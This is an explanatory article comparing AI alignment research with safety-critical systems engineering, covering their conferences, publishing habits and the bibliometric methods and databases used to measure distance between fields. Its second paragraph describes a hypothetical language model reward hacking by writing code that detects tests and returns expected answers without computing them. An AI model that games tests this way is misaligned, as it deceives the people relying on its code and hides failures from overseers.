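# The separation between AI alignment research and safety-critical systems engineering: venues, citations, authors and terms

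## Which two literatures are being compared, and where does each publish?

AI alignment research and safety-critical systems engineering both study how complex technical systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers, users or society intend. Most of it dates from the last fifteen years or so, and it concentrates on systems that learn their behaviour from data. Safety-critical systems engineering (or safety engineering) deals with systems whose failure can kill people or cause serious damage, such as aircraft, railway signalling, reactors and infusion pumps. It developed around the missile and aviation programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, and much of its daily work is persuading regulators that systems are safe.

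Reward hacking is a typical alignment problem. For example, a company trains a language model to write software and rewards it whenever the program passes a set of automatic tests. The model then produces code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers without computing them. That code earns the reward, so training makes the model produce more of it. The problem is hard to catch because the model's score stays high.

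An example from safety engineering is a car braking on a wet road. Anti-lock brakes have to ease off when a wheel turns much more slowly than the car is moving, but the controller estimates the car's speed largely from the speed of the wheels. If all four wheels start to slip together, the estimate drops too. The controller then underestimates the slip and keeps the pressure on, so the wheels lock and the driver can no longer steer, even though every part has worked to its specification.

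In both cases, a system satisfies a written criterion that stood in for what people wanted, which is one reason to expect researchers in the two fields to have something to learn from each other. Safety engineers have settled terms for the wet-road case, three of which matter here.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Locked wheels at speed are a hazard because they may kill someone at a pedestrian crossing, even though they may hurt nobody on an empty, straight road.

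Dependability is the justified trust that a system will deliver its service. It covers reliability (the service continues without failure), availability (the service is there when someone needs it), safety (the service does not cause catastrophe) and some related properties. A system can have one of these properties without another. A car that won't start is safe but unavailable, and the wet-road controller is reliable, judged by its specification, but unsafe.

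A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For the brakes, the top claim might be that the driver keeps control of the steering during emergency braking on public roads. Narrower claims, roughly one for each hazard, support the top claim, and track tests, fault analyses and inspection records support the narrower ones. The setting matters because evidence from a dry test track does not support a claim about braking in rain.

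### Where alignment researchers publish

Alignment has no large conference of its own with the standing of the general machine-learning conferences. Alignment researchers who want peer review mostly submit their papers to three of those: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three draw machine-learning researchers from universities and companies and hide authors' names from reviewers. ICLR also posts its reviews publicly online.

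NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, dates from 1987 and grew out of an invitation-only meeting on neural networks at Snowbird, Utah. Attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to about 26,400 registrants in 2025, according to the NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet, although its separate figures for San Diego, Mexico City and online attendance add up to nearly 1,000 more. The 2025 review process involved 21,921 technical reviewers, 641 ethics reviewers and over 2,200 area chairs of two ranks. The programme chairs checked by hand many of the decisions that didn't match the reviewers' scores, but they didn't have time to check them all, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

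NeurIPS is still growing fast. The 2026 meeting is split between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. ELLIS's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), an overview from a European network of AI researchers, reports 9,112 accepted items for the conference, up from 6,233 a year earlier. Both totals cover several tracks, so they are not comparable with the 2025 main-track count given below. NeurIPS (2026) also accepted 102 of 477 workshop proposals for the 2026 meeting. Workshops matter for alignment because people often present early work there.

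Most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with alignment. The fact sheet's summary of the seven prize-winning papers of 2025 covers diffusion models, attention mechanisms, online learning theory and scaling laws. A comparison that used the whole conference to represent alignment research would mostly measure machine learning in general.

Outside the conferences, much of the field's work appears on arXiv, AI laboratories' websites and online forums. Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, a free server for papers that have not yet gone through peer review, in 1991. Its moderators check that submissions are scholarly and on topic but do not referee them. Laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish research reports on their own websites, and some of these never go to a conference. Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, in 2009. The team that now runs it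 opened the Alignment Forum in 2018 as a narrower site where only approved members can post directly. Readers review posts there by commenting and voting after publication. Some posts get detailed criticism, and others get almost none.

### Where safety engineers publish

On the engineering side, the outlet most like a computer-science conference is SafeComp, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. Technical Committee 7 of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS TC7) established it in 1979 (SafeComp, 2022). It is an annual, single-track meeting. The 2026 call for papers covers the development, assessment, operation and maintenance of safety-critical computer systems. At least three members of the programme committee review each paper, according to the leaflet for the 2026 meeting (SafeComp, 2025), and Springer publishes the accepted papers.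 The organisers also take practical experience reports, in which engineers can describe what happened on a real project.

The conference is small. The 2022 meeting in Munich drew 156 experts from 18 countries. According to the organisers' closing slides, KTH's *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025), the 2025 meeting in Stockholm had 140 people at the main conference and 198 including the workshops, about 60% of them from outside Sweden and half from industry. The following comparison with NeurIPS draws on those slides, the description of the proceedings volume, *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security* (2025), and the NeurIPS fact sheet.

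| | NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | SafeComp 2025 (main conference) |
|---|---|---|
| Conference founded | 1987 | 1979 |
| Papers submitted | 21,575 | 79 |
| Papers accepted | 5,290 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 24.5% | 19% |
| People, including workshops | about 26,400 | 198 |

SafeComp's reviewers were, if anything, the stricter of the two that year, but SafeComp publishes far fewer papers. Researchr's bibliographic index *SAFECOMP* lists 1,386 publications for 1993 to 2023, about a quarter of what the NeurIPS main track accepted in 2025 alone. The 2026 SafeComp meeting in Valencia was somewhat larger than the one in Stockholm, and its *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) lists 23 papers in ten sessions, 30 short position papers and eight workshops.

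The difference in size alone will distort a naive citation count. A writer who drew references at random from the main papers of the two 2025 conferences would pick a SafeComp paper about once in 350 draws, even with no prejudice against engineers. The two fields are closer in size than the two conferences, since alignment is a small part of NeurIPS and safety engineers publish in many other places, but the difference still skews the count in the same direction.

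Several of those other venues are older or closer to practice. The IEEE/IFIP International Conference on Dependable Systems and Networks (DSN) descends from a symposium on fault-tolerant computing that began in 1971. It has an industry track as well as a research track, and it covers dependability broadly. DSN's *Accepted Papers* (2026) includes papers on topics ranging from radiation faults in machine-learning chips to attacks on the internet's naming system. The International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE), which dates from 1990, covers how software fails and how to predict failures. The International System Safety Conference (ISSC) belongs to the International System Safety Society, a professional body with roots in American aerospace and defence, and its audience is mostly people who do hazard analysis for a living.

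The other two core venues are Elsevier journals. *Safety Science* started in 1976 as the *Journal of Occupational Accidents* and still publishes a lot of work on people and organisations. *Reliability Engineering and System Safety* started in 1980 and tends to publish work on probability and risk models. Both use conventional journal peer review. A sample of safety engineering drawn from SafeComp will therefore be weighted towards computing, while one drawn from *Safety Science* will be closer to social science.

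### How publishing habits differ

An alignment result often appears more than once. It may start as a forum post, become an arXiv preprint and reach a conference a year later under a different title, with a more accessible version on a laboratory's website. The posts link to earlier work in the text and seldom include a formal reference list. Journal papers can now also appear a second time. NeurIPS (2026) announced a track at its 2026 conference for presenting 88 papers from machine-learning and statistics journals. Anyone counting these publications has to decide which versions are the same work and whether a hyperlink is a citation.

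SafeComp, by contrast, does not accept papers that are already published or under review elsewhere, so each result tends to be published only once. Engineers do have informal channels, such as the System Safety mailing list at Bielefeld University, where the organisers of SASSUR, a SafeComp workshop on system assurance, sent their 2026 call for papers. But mailing lists are more for discussing work than for publishing it.

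Safety-critical engineering has many standards, which alignment mostly lacks. Committees write them over years, and companies build to them because regulators and customers expect it. Titles in the 2026 SafeComp programme mention ISO 26262 for road vehicles, ARP4754B for aircraft development and IEC 63187 for defence systems. A research finding that enters a standard can shape thousands of products, but engineers who use the finding will cite the standard instead of the original paper.

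Much of the rest never becomes public. A manufacturer's safety cases, hazard logs and internal incident reports usually belong to the company, which shows them to a regulator or customer in confidence. Half of the people at the Stockholm meeting came from industry, so a large share of what that community knows is probably in such files. AI laboratories also keep plenty of their work private.

A citation count covers only formal references between published documents. It misses contact between the fields such as an alignment researcher linking to an accident investigation in a forum post, or a brake engineer changing a confidential hazard analysis after reading a laboratory's report on reward hacking. There may therefore be more contact than low citation figures indicate. How much more is hard to say, because outsiders cannot check the missing documents. The coverage of the public databases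 is a separate problem.

### Machine learning in cars and aircraft

Machine-learning assurance lies between the two fields. Its researchers try to show that a vehicle, aircraft or medical device with a learned component is safe enough to use. The standard example is the neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera image. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so the older method of checking software against its specification does not work, and engineers have had to borrow from machine learning.

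Papers on this problem appear in both literatures. Schuster and colleagues published one in the 2022 SafeComp proceedings, on formally compensating for imprecise object detection. At a computer-vision conference in 2026, in the CVF workshop *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*, Zimmermann and colleagues presented a method for predicting when a detector will miss a safety-critical object. Classifying papers by venue would put these two in different fields. It would also group the second with a paper from the same workshop on stopping image generators from copying their training images, a problem that a brake engineer would not consider one of safety.

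AI is no longer a fringe topic in safety engineering. AI-based systems were already prominent at SafeComp 2022 in Munich, according to the host institute's release, Fraunhofer IKS's *SafeComp 2022 in Munich delivers positive results* (2022). Of the 23 main papers at SafeComp in 2026, ten have titles that mention AI or machine learning. Seven of the ten are about assuring an AI component, such as a paper on the statistical risk of a classifier. The other three use learning as a tool, for instance to decide which software tests to run first. By this rough count from titles, seven to ten of the 23 papers could be assigned to either literature, depending on how the two are defined.

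The way a study classifies a paper can change how far apart the fields look. Suppose an assurance paper has 40 references, 20 to machine-learning papers, 12 to safety engineering and 8 elsewhere. If the study files the paper under safety engineering, half of its references cross into AI. If the study files it under AI, 30% cross into safety engineering. If the study drops it as a hybrid, none of those references count as contact, and the fields look further apart. The 20 machine-learning references may also all concern image recognition, in which case they show contact between safety engineering and machine learning but none with alignment research.

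Large language models are making it harder to sort papers into the two literatures. Geissler and colleagues presented a paper at SafeComp in 2026 on hazardous failures in systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that alignment researchers also study. A classifier trained on vocabulary would probably label the paper as engineering, because its title contains the engineering phrase "obscure hazardous failure conditions", but one based on the kind of system studied could just as well label it as alignment.

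## How can the distance between two research fields be measured?

After sorting papers into two fields, a study can count the citations between them, the people who publish in both and the words that both use. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (Pugh, Crossley and Hamis, 2026) measured all three for research on agent-based models, which simulate large numbers of cells, animals or patients that each follow simple rules. Ecologists, epidemiologists and cancer researchers build these models with much the same mathematics, but 83% of the citations from ecology papers to biology papers in the collection went to ecology papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 91% published in only one subfield. Ecologists also have their own name for the method, "individual-based model".

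### Citations

The simplest measure is the cross-citation rate, the share of one field's references that go to the other:

$$r_{A \to B} = \frac{c_{AB}}{c_A}$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is the number of references from field A to field B, and $c_A$ is the total number of references in A's papers. The rate from A to B can differ from the rate from B to A. For example, engineers might read alignment papers while alignment researchers ignore engineering. A study therefore needs both rates, because their average would hide the difference.

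The trouble with the raw rate is that big fields attract more citations just by being big. *Quantifying the higher-order influence of scientific publications* (2020) reports a correlation above 0.9 between disciplines' citation flows and their size. The usual correction is to divide the observed number of references by the number one would expect if authors picked references blindly from a pool of citable papers:

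$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{c_{AB}}{c_A \times s_B}$$

where $s_B$ is field B's share of the pool. A ratio of 1 means that A cites B as often as blind choice would. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Alignment citing engineering | Engineering citing alignment |
|---|---|---|
| References made | 40,000 | 6,000 |
| References to the other field | 80 | 300 |
| Raw rate | 0.2% | 5% |
| Other field's share of the pool | 2% | 10% |
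| Expected references | 800 | 600 |
| Observed over expected | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the raw rates, engineers cite alignment 25 times as often as alignment researchers cite engineering. But alignment makes up five times as much of the pool, so engineers had five times as many papers to find. Once the ratio adjusts for this, the difference is 5-fold. Both ratios are also below 1, which means each field cites the other less often than random choice would. The engineers' 5% rate is half what random choice would produce.

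The ratio depends heavily on the pool. If the pool in the example were all of science, and safety engineering made up 0.05% of it, the expected number of references would be 20. The same 80 references would then give a ratio of 4, which could be misread as a preference for citing safety engineering. *Co-citations in context* (2019) compared real reference lists with a pool drawn from all the disciplines in a large citation database. The fit was poor because papers cite mostly within their own network of disciplines, and a pool limited to that network fitted better. For alignment and safety engineering, a pool of computer science and engineering papers seems more sensible than all of science, but its exact boundary is a matter of judgment.

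Studies also disagree about what "size" means. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compute the expected number of citations from subfield $i$ to subfield $j$ as

$$E_{ij} = \frac{N_i}{N} \times \frac{N_j}{N} \times C$$

where $N_i$ and $N_j$ are numbers of papers, $N$ is the total number of papers and $C$ the total number of citations. Their text describes holding each subfield's citation totals fixed, which this formula does not do. As a result, a subfield whose papers have long reference lists will seem to cite everyone more than expected. The activity index in *On the Normalization and Visualization of Author Co-Citation Data* (2009) uses citation totals for both sides, which fixes that problem and creates another. If nobody cites safety engineering much, the expected number falls too, and general neglect looks like normal treatment.

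Correcting for field size can reverse a ranking. In the biology data, ecology looks more inward than cancer research, with 83% of its citations going to its own subfield compared with 69%. But ecology supplies half of the biology papers, and when Pugh and colleagues assigned subfields at random, about 58–65% of ecology's citations still went to ecology, compared with 2–5% for cancer research. Cancer researchers therefore cite one another at roughly 18 times the chance rate, and ecologists at about 1.4 times. Even if ecologists cited only one another, their ratio could not be much above 1.6, so the measure somewhat understates how inward large fields are.

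Even closely related fields normally favour their own papers when citing. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) linked 32,559 papers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision by matching their claims and abstracts. Most flows between the three communities fell below a uniform baseline, and the actual citations among the papers showed the same pattern. A ratio below 1 between alignment and safety engineering would therefore be normal, but a ratio of 0.1 might not be.

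Two papers can also be close without either citing the other. Bibliographic coupling links papers that share a reference, and co-citation links papers that a third paper cites together, in the definitions of *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023). If $R_p$ is the set of references in paper $p$, and $Q_p$ is the set of papers that cite $p$, then for papers $p$ and $q$

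$$\text{coupling} = |R_p \cap R_q|, \qquad \text{co-citation} = |Q_p \cap Q_q|$$

The coupling of two papers is the number of references they share, and their co-citation is the number of later papers that cite both. If a paper on reward hacking and a paper on anti-lock brakes share only one reference, an accident investigation, their coupling is 1, even if neither team has heard of the other. If one survey later cites both papers, their co-citation is also 1. To compare fields, a study can average each score over all pairs with one paper from each field, then compare that average with the average within each field.

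Coupling can be measured as soon as two papers are published, whereas co-citation starts at zero and grows slowly. But coupling also counts shared references that are irrelevant to the distance between fields. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind most language models, has over 21,000 citations in the data of Li and colleagues. An alignment paper and a SafeComp paper on language models could easily both cite it without any contact between the two fields.

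Researchers have not settled which kind of citation link groups papers best. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, tested how well each method grouped together the works cited by papers with at least 100 references, and found that direct citation did best. Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, judged the groups by how similar the papers' texts were, and found that bibliographic coupling did better than direct citation and co-citation. An advantage of using direct citation to measure the distance between two fields is that a reader can look up each reference and see why it was cited.

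### People

The Jaccard overlap of two sets of authors is the number who have published in both fields, divided by the number who have published in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Author overlap runs from 0 (no shared authors) to 1 (the same authors in both fields), but its maximum is lower when the fields differ in size. If alignment had 10,000 authors and safety engineering had 2,000, the overlap could not exceed 0.2 even if every safety engineering author also published on alignment. Reporting shared authors as a percentage of each field is clearer. In this example, 100 shared authors would be 1% of alignment authors and 5% of safety engineering authors.

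The share of authors who publish in both fields depends on which authors and papers are counted. Pugh and colleagues left out authors with only one paper, since they usually can't appear in two fields. Of the remaining cancer authors, 28% had also published in ecology or epidemiology. The figure rose to 66% when they added a catch-all category for other biology papers.

Author sets contain nothing about who works with whom. For that, researchers build a co-authorship network and compute its homophily, the share of links that join members of the same field. The E–I index uses the same two counts. With $I$ for links inside a field and $E$ for links between fields,

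$$H = \frac{I}{E+I}, \qquad EI = \frac{E-I}{E+I} = 1 - 2H$$

The index runs from −1, when every link is internal, to +1, when every link is external. Since each number can be computed from the other, reporting both adds no information.

Neither homophily nor the E–I index is much use without the group sizes. If a network is 80% alignment researchers and 20% engineers, all equally active and choosing co-authors without regard to field, homophily is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$ and the E–I index is −0.36. Anyone who took an index of 0 to mean "no preference" would wrongly infer a division between the fields. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025) warn about this error in *Homophily in Complex Networks*. The error can go the other way when there are many small groups. In *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (2022), links were denser within teams than between them, but the index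 was positive because any one team has far more outsiders than members.

Differences in activity also distort the index. In *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024) generated artificial networks in which they set people's preference for their own group. The E–I index varied linearly with this preference only when the groups were equal in size and equally active. They instead estimate the preference itself, as a number $h$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral. They count the link arrangements that are possible given each group's total number of links, and choose the $h$ that makes the observed number of cross-group links most likely. This method would suit alignment and safety engineering, which probably differ in both size and activity.

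One can also take distance literally. The shortest path between two authors is the smallest number of co-authorship links that connects them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, who applied homophily and path lengths to AI safety and AI ethics, compare the average path between fields with the average path inside them:

$$\Delta = \bar{d}_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{d}_{AA} + \bar{d}_{BB}\right)$$

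A value of 0 means that people in different fields are no further apart than people in the same field. But the average leaves out pairs with no connecting path, so two fields with hardly any contact can look close because of the few pairs that do connect. It helps to also report the share of pairs that can reach each other within a set number of steps, such as five.

Papers with very long author lists shorten the paths throughout a co-authorship network. A paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 links, many of them between people who have never spoken. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students who mapped 200 AI safety papers, reduces the weight of each link to $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for a paper with $n$ authors. Each link from a 100-author paper then has a weight of about 0.1.

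### Words

The crudest way to compare vocabularies is to list each field's characteristic terms and compute the Jaccard overlap of the lists. This counts "agent-based model" and "individual-based model" as different, although they name the same method. It also counts a word as shared when the two fields use it in different senses.

Log-odds pick out the words that separate two fields. If $p_A(w)$ is the share of field A's running text that consists of the word $w$, the score is

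$$\delta(w) = \ln\frac{p_A(w)}{1-p_A(w)} - \ln\frac{p_B(w)}{1-p_B(w)}$$

Suppose "hazard" made up 40 of every 100,000 words in engineering papers and 2 of every 100,000 in alignment papers. The odds ratio would be about 20, and the word's score, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, would be about 3. A word that is equally common in both fields scores 0. If a word never occurs in one field, its score is infinite, so researchers usually add a small number to every count first. Rare words still get erratic scores. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they plotted each word's log-odds against its number of occurrences, so readers can discount the rare words. This method ranks words but doesn't give an overall distance between the fields.

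Jensen–Shannon divergence does give a single distance. It uses entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess the next word drawn from a text:

$$D = S\!\left(\frac{p_A + p_B}{2}\right) - \frac{S(p_A) + S(p_B)}{2}, \qquad S(p) = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often two fields use each word, ignoring word order and meaning. It measures how much harder it is to guess a randomly chosen word when equal amounts of text from the two fields are mixed than when they are kept separate. It ranges from 0, when both fields use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no words in common.

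*Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (Dias, Gerlach and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that replaces $S$ with $1 - \sum_w p(w)^2$ and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. It compares 225 specialties across about 21 million papers. The rank correlation between word distance and a distance based on citations was 0.76 by Spearman's measure and 0.57 by Kendall's, which is stricter. Fields whose papers cite each other tend to use similar words, but there are many exceptions, so a study of vocabulary cannot replace a study of citations.

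Embedding similarity can deal with synonyms. A language model turns each abstract into a long list of numbers, and the score for two abstracts is the cosine of the angle between their lists $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh averaged this score over pairs of papers from the two fields, year by year. A score of 0.4 has no fixed meaning because a different model would give a different number, so the average between the fields has to be compared with the average within each field. Topic can also outweigh everything else in the score. A paper on reward hacking and a paper on anti-lock brakes may describe the same kind of failure and still score low, because one is about software tests and the other is about wheels.

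### Null models

A null model shows what a measure would read if field membership made no difference. One common method is to shuffle the labels. The researcher leaves every link in place, hands out the field labels again at random, recomputes the measure and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Pugh and colleagues shuffled labels only among papers from the same year, so that each subfield kept its size in every year. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles are at least as extreme as the real data, then

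$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

None of the 1,000 shuffles reached the real figures, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. Shuffling within years rules out the sizes and ages of the fields as the sole cause of a split.

Shuffling the labels does not rule out differences in activity. If alignment researchers have many more co-authors than engineers do, shuffling moves some engineers into those well-connected positions, so the shuffled groups no longer have the same number of links as the real ones. The other common method, rewiring, avoids this by giving everyone new partners while keeping their label and number of links. The researcher cuts every link in half, so that an author with five co-authors has five loose ends, and then joins the loose ends at random. If the real network still has fewer cross-field links than the rewired ones, then neither group size nor a few very busy authors can explain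 the gap.

Researchers were comparing real networks with random ones as early as 1938, when Moreno and Jennings published work in which 26 girls at a training school in New York State each named three preferred dining partners. They compared the answers with seven random versions in which each girl still made three choices. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) recounts this history and explains that it is better to fix each node's number of links, because almost any real network looks richly structured compared with a completely random one.

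They also show that results can depend on which networks one counts as different from each other. If four people have two, two, one and one links, for example, the chance that a random network connects all four is 1/4, 1/3 or 8/15, depending on that choice.

A paper with ten authors creates 45 co-authorship links, and rewiring these one by one would destroy the clustering that every co-authorship network has. For data on groups, *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) describes rewiring who belonged to which group before building the network of pairs. For co-authorship, that means reassigning authors to papers.

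Both null models are fairly easy to reject. In the shuffled biology data, 64–69% of ecology authors also published in epidemiology or cancer research, because shuffling in effect assigned each paper's subject at random. Researchers don't choose subjects at random, so almost any two fields would appear separate by this test. A small p-value shows that a boundary exists, but judging its strength requires the size of the gap between the observed and expected values, ideally compared with the same gap for another pair of neighbouring fields.

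### Choices that change the answer

The easiest way to define a field is by venue. Li and colleagues, for example, took 106,622 full papers from 13 AI conferences. Defining a field by venue works badly for alignment, whose papers are so scattered that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect some of their safety papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Even an established field has unclear boundaries. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 one major index labelled 281 journals as neuroscience and another labelled 608. Klavans and Boyack advise against using journal-based disciplines because they found them much less accurate than clusters of papers.

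Keyword searches can find papers in any venue. Fontaine and colleagues used keywords to pick 26,374 AI papers out of about 856,000 in neuroscience. But this method can make a comparison of terms circular. If a study finds safety engineering papers by searching for "hazard", that word will be overrepresented in its sample. Citation clusters create the same problem for comparisons of citations. The algorithm groups papers that cite one another heavily, so a low citation rate between clusters is partly a result of the method.

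Pugh and colleagues had a language model sort abstracts by subject, which avoids both problems but makes some mistakes. Human readers agreed with the model on 93% of a sample of abstracts it had labelled as ecology, but found that about 11% of the papers it had rejected as not biology were biology.

The choice of time window matters because alignment research is young, and an engineering paper from 1995 had almost none of it to cite. *The evolution of knowledge within and across fields in modern physics* (2020) accounts for this by calculating expected citations separately for each pair of citing and cited years. In the invented example, suppose half of the engineers' 6,000 references go to works older than alignment research. Excluding them leaves 3,000 references, of which 300 go to alignment, so the raw rate rises from 5% to 10%. Alignment would also make up a larger share of the works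 that remain, so the ratio of actual to expected citations might hardly change.

A reference count gives a paper named in a list of related work the same weight as one whose method the citing paper depends on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score safety and ethics papers from 1 to 4 for how much they engage with the other field. A 2 means a passing mention, and a 3 means the paper discusses the other field's positions. About 40% of the safety papers and 25% of the ethics papers referred to the other field. Fewer than 5% of all papers scored 3 or more on either this scale or a companion scale for combining the two fields' ideas.

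Such scores are not very reliable. On the engagement scale, the initial agreement was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figure is not an independent check. Still, the drop from 40% to under 5% is too large for scoring errors alone to explain. A simple count of citations between alignment and safety engineering could overstate real use by a similar margin.

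### Citations or co-authorship

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because it is direct evidence that people worked together, whereas a citation is a noisy sign of influence. *What holds AI safety together?* similarly argues that an author may cite a paper to praise it, to attack it or out of habit, while a joint paper publicly acknowledges collaboration. The students also couldn't find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for age in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints.

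The main objection to using co-authorship as a measure is that it misses what people learn by reading. An alignment researcher can take a hazard analysis method from a textbook, use it properly and cite it without ever meeting an engineer. Roytburg and Miller accept this and say their result measures social and institutional separation, which doesn't necessarily mean that ideas fail to pass between the fields. A commenter on the students' post made the related point about scale that about 5,000 papers cite just one of their 200 papers, the 2016 research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

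Measures of people and measures of papers can give opposite results. Fontaine and colleagues found AI research in almost all of the neuroscience journals they studied, but the people doing it became increasingly isolated in the field's co-authorship network between 1970 and 2019. A study of the journals alone would have reported integration and missed the widening split between researchers.

The main question for alignment and safety engineering is whether each field uses the other's knowledge, and citations are better evidence of this than co-authorship. A high rate of co-authorship would be stronger evidence of a connection than a low rate would be of separation. A low rate would be fairly weak evidence because a brake engineer and a language-model researcher rarely have a reason to write a paper together.

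## Which databases can be used, and what do they miss?

A citation study needs reference lists, a co-authorship study needs reliable author names, and a vocabulary study needs at least abstracts. No database has all of these for both fields. Many of the gaps occur because documents lack a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that a publisher registers for a document and that many databases use to match references to papers. Safety engineers publish mostly with Springer, Elsevier and IEEE, which register DOIs routinely, but much of the alignment literature has no DOIs.

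### What each database holds

Crossref is the non-profit organisation through which most scholarly publishers register DOIs. Publishers can also deposit abstracts and reference lists there, which Crossref passes on without cleaning. dblp is a computer science bibliography that its staff curate largely by hand, so it is a good source for listing everything a conference published. It leaves out abstracts because, according to dblp, they fall under the same copyright as full papers.

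OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022, combines Crossref with the discontinued Microsoft Academic Graph and other sources. Borrego and Urbano (2025) counted 271 million works in its standard version, of which 40% had no abstract and 64% had no references. The total includes over 1.7 million library guides and many other items that are not research papers, so conference papers probably lack abstracts and references less often than these figures suggest.

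Semantic Scholar belongs to the Allen Institute for AI. *S2ORC* (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described its open corpus, which had 81.1 million papers. The corpus included the full text of 8.1 million of them, and software had marked each mention of a cited work in that text. Full text lets a researcher check how a paper uses the works it cites.

Web of Science, Scopus and Dimensions are commercial databases. The Merged Academic Corpus, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and two other sources.

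| Database | Reference lists | Abstracts | Author identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| dblp | Only from Crossref and OpenCitations | None | Own profiles, some ORCIDs |
| Crossref | If the publisher deposits them | If the publisher deposits them | ORCIDs, if deposited |
| OpenAlex | 36% of records | 60% of records | Own profiles |
| Semantic Scholar | Yes, partly extracted from full text | Mostly | Own profiles |
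| Scopus, Web of Science | Yes | Mostly | Own profiles |
| Dimensions | Yes | Mostly | Own profiles |
| CSET corpus | Combined from its sources | 49% of records | Names, plus identifiers where available |

An ORCID is a code that researchers register for themselves and keep when they change their name or employer. OpenCitations is an open collection of citation links.

CSET's corpus is closed to outsiders because of its licences, but anyone can use the Map of Science, an online tool that sorts the corpus into nearly 92,000 clusters. Users can't search the map for a particular paper or author, according to the *Documentation* from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), so it can't supply a cross-citation count. When CSET last rebuilt the clusters, in December 2025, it first set aside every paper less than 1,000 days old and later attached those papers to existing clusters, according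 to ETO's *Documentation* of the clusters. Papers from after about March 2023, including most research on the alignment of large language models, therefore did not affect the cluster boundaries.

CSET publishes some of its labels in a free file that adds subject predictions to OpenAlex records, including whether an AI paper concerns AI safety. The AI safety label is useful because, as ETO points out, the leading repositories have no single category for the subject. But the label is broad, covering explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment. In the test reported in ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, about 27% of the papers that the classifier labelled as AI safety were not about AI safety by human judgment, and the classifier missed about 20% of the papers that were.

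### NeurIPS and ICML

dblp lists the volumes of both conferences. NeurIPS papers can now have DOIs, and Fitzgerald, Funke and colleagues (2024) have one for their paper at the 2024 meeting. Whether the conference also deposits reference lists with its DOIs is unclear. ICML's publisher, PMLR, identifies the 2025 papers by volume and page number, with no DOI in the listing. An author can't fix this alone, because Crossref only accepts registrations from member publishers.

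Missing DOIs are common in computer science. *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023) found that about 260,000 of the 320,000 open-access conference publications in dblp had no DOI. This is an unusually bad case because the sample leaves out paywalled proceedings. In *A bibliometric analysis of citation diversity in accessibility and HCI research* (2021), 78% of the citing and cited documents had a DOI.

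A paper can have a DOI but no reference list in Crossref. In 2019, dblp staff drew 200,000 DOIs at random from their own records and found references at Crossref for 28.5% of them. Crossref made all deposited references public in 2022, so the share is probably higher now.

Li and colleagues' study of AI subfields shows how a DOI-based method might lose papers. The study took DOIs from dblp, used them to fetch records from OpenAlex, and found 23,135 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined for 2000 to mid-2024. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) collected papers from the NeurIPS website and found 24,772 for that conference alone. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the second covers 1987 to 2024 and the first leaves out short papers. Still, three conferences should have far more papers than one, and missing DOIs are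 a likely reason the first count is lower.

Leaving out papers without DOIs overstates how often alignment papers cite safety engineering and understates how often engineering papers cite alignment. Suppose an alignment paper has 50 references, of which one is to a SafeComp paper with a DOI and 20 are to papers without DOIs. The true rate is 2%, but data that link only DOIs would contain 30 references and give 3.3%. If an engineering paper has 30 references, three of them to ICML alignment papers without DOIs, the true rate is 10% and the measured rate is zero.

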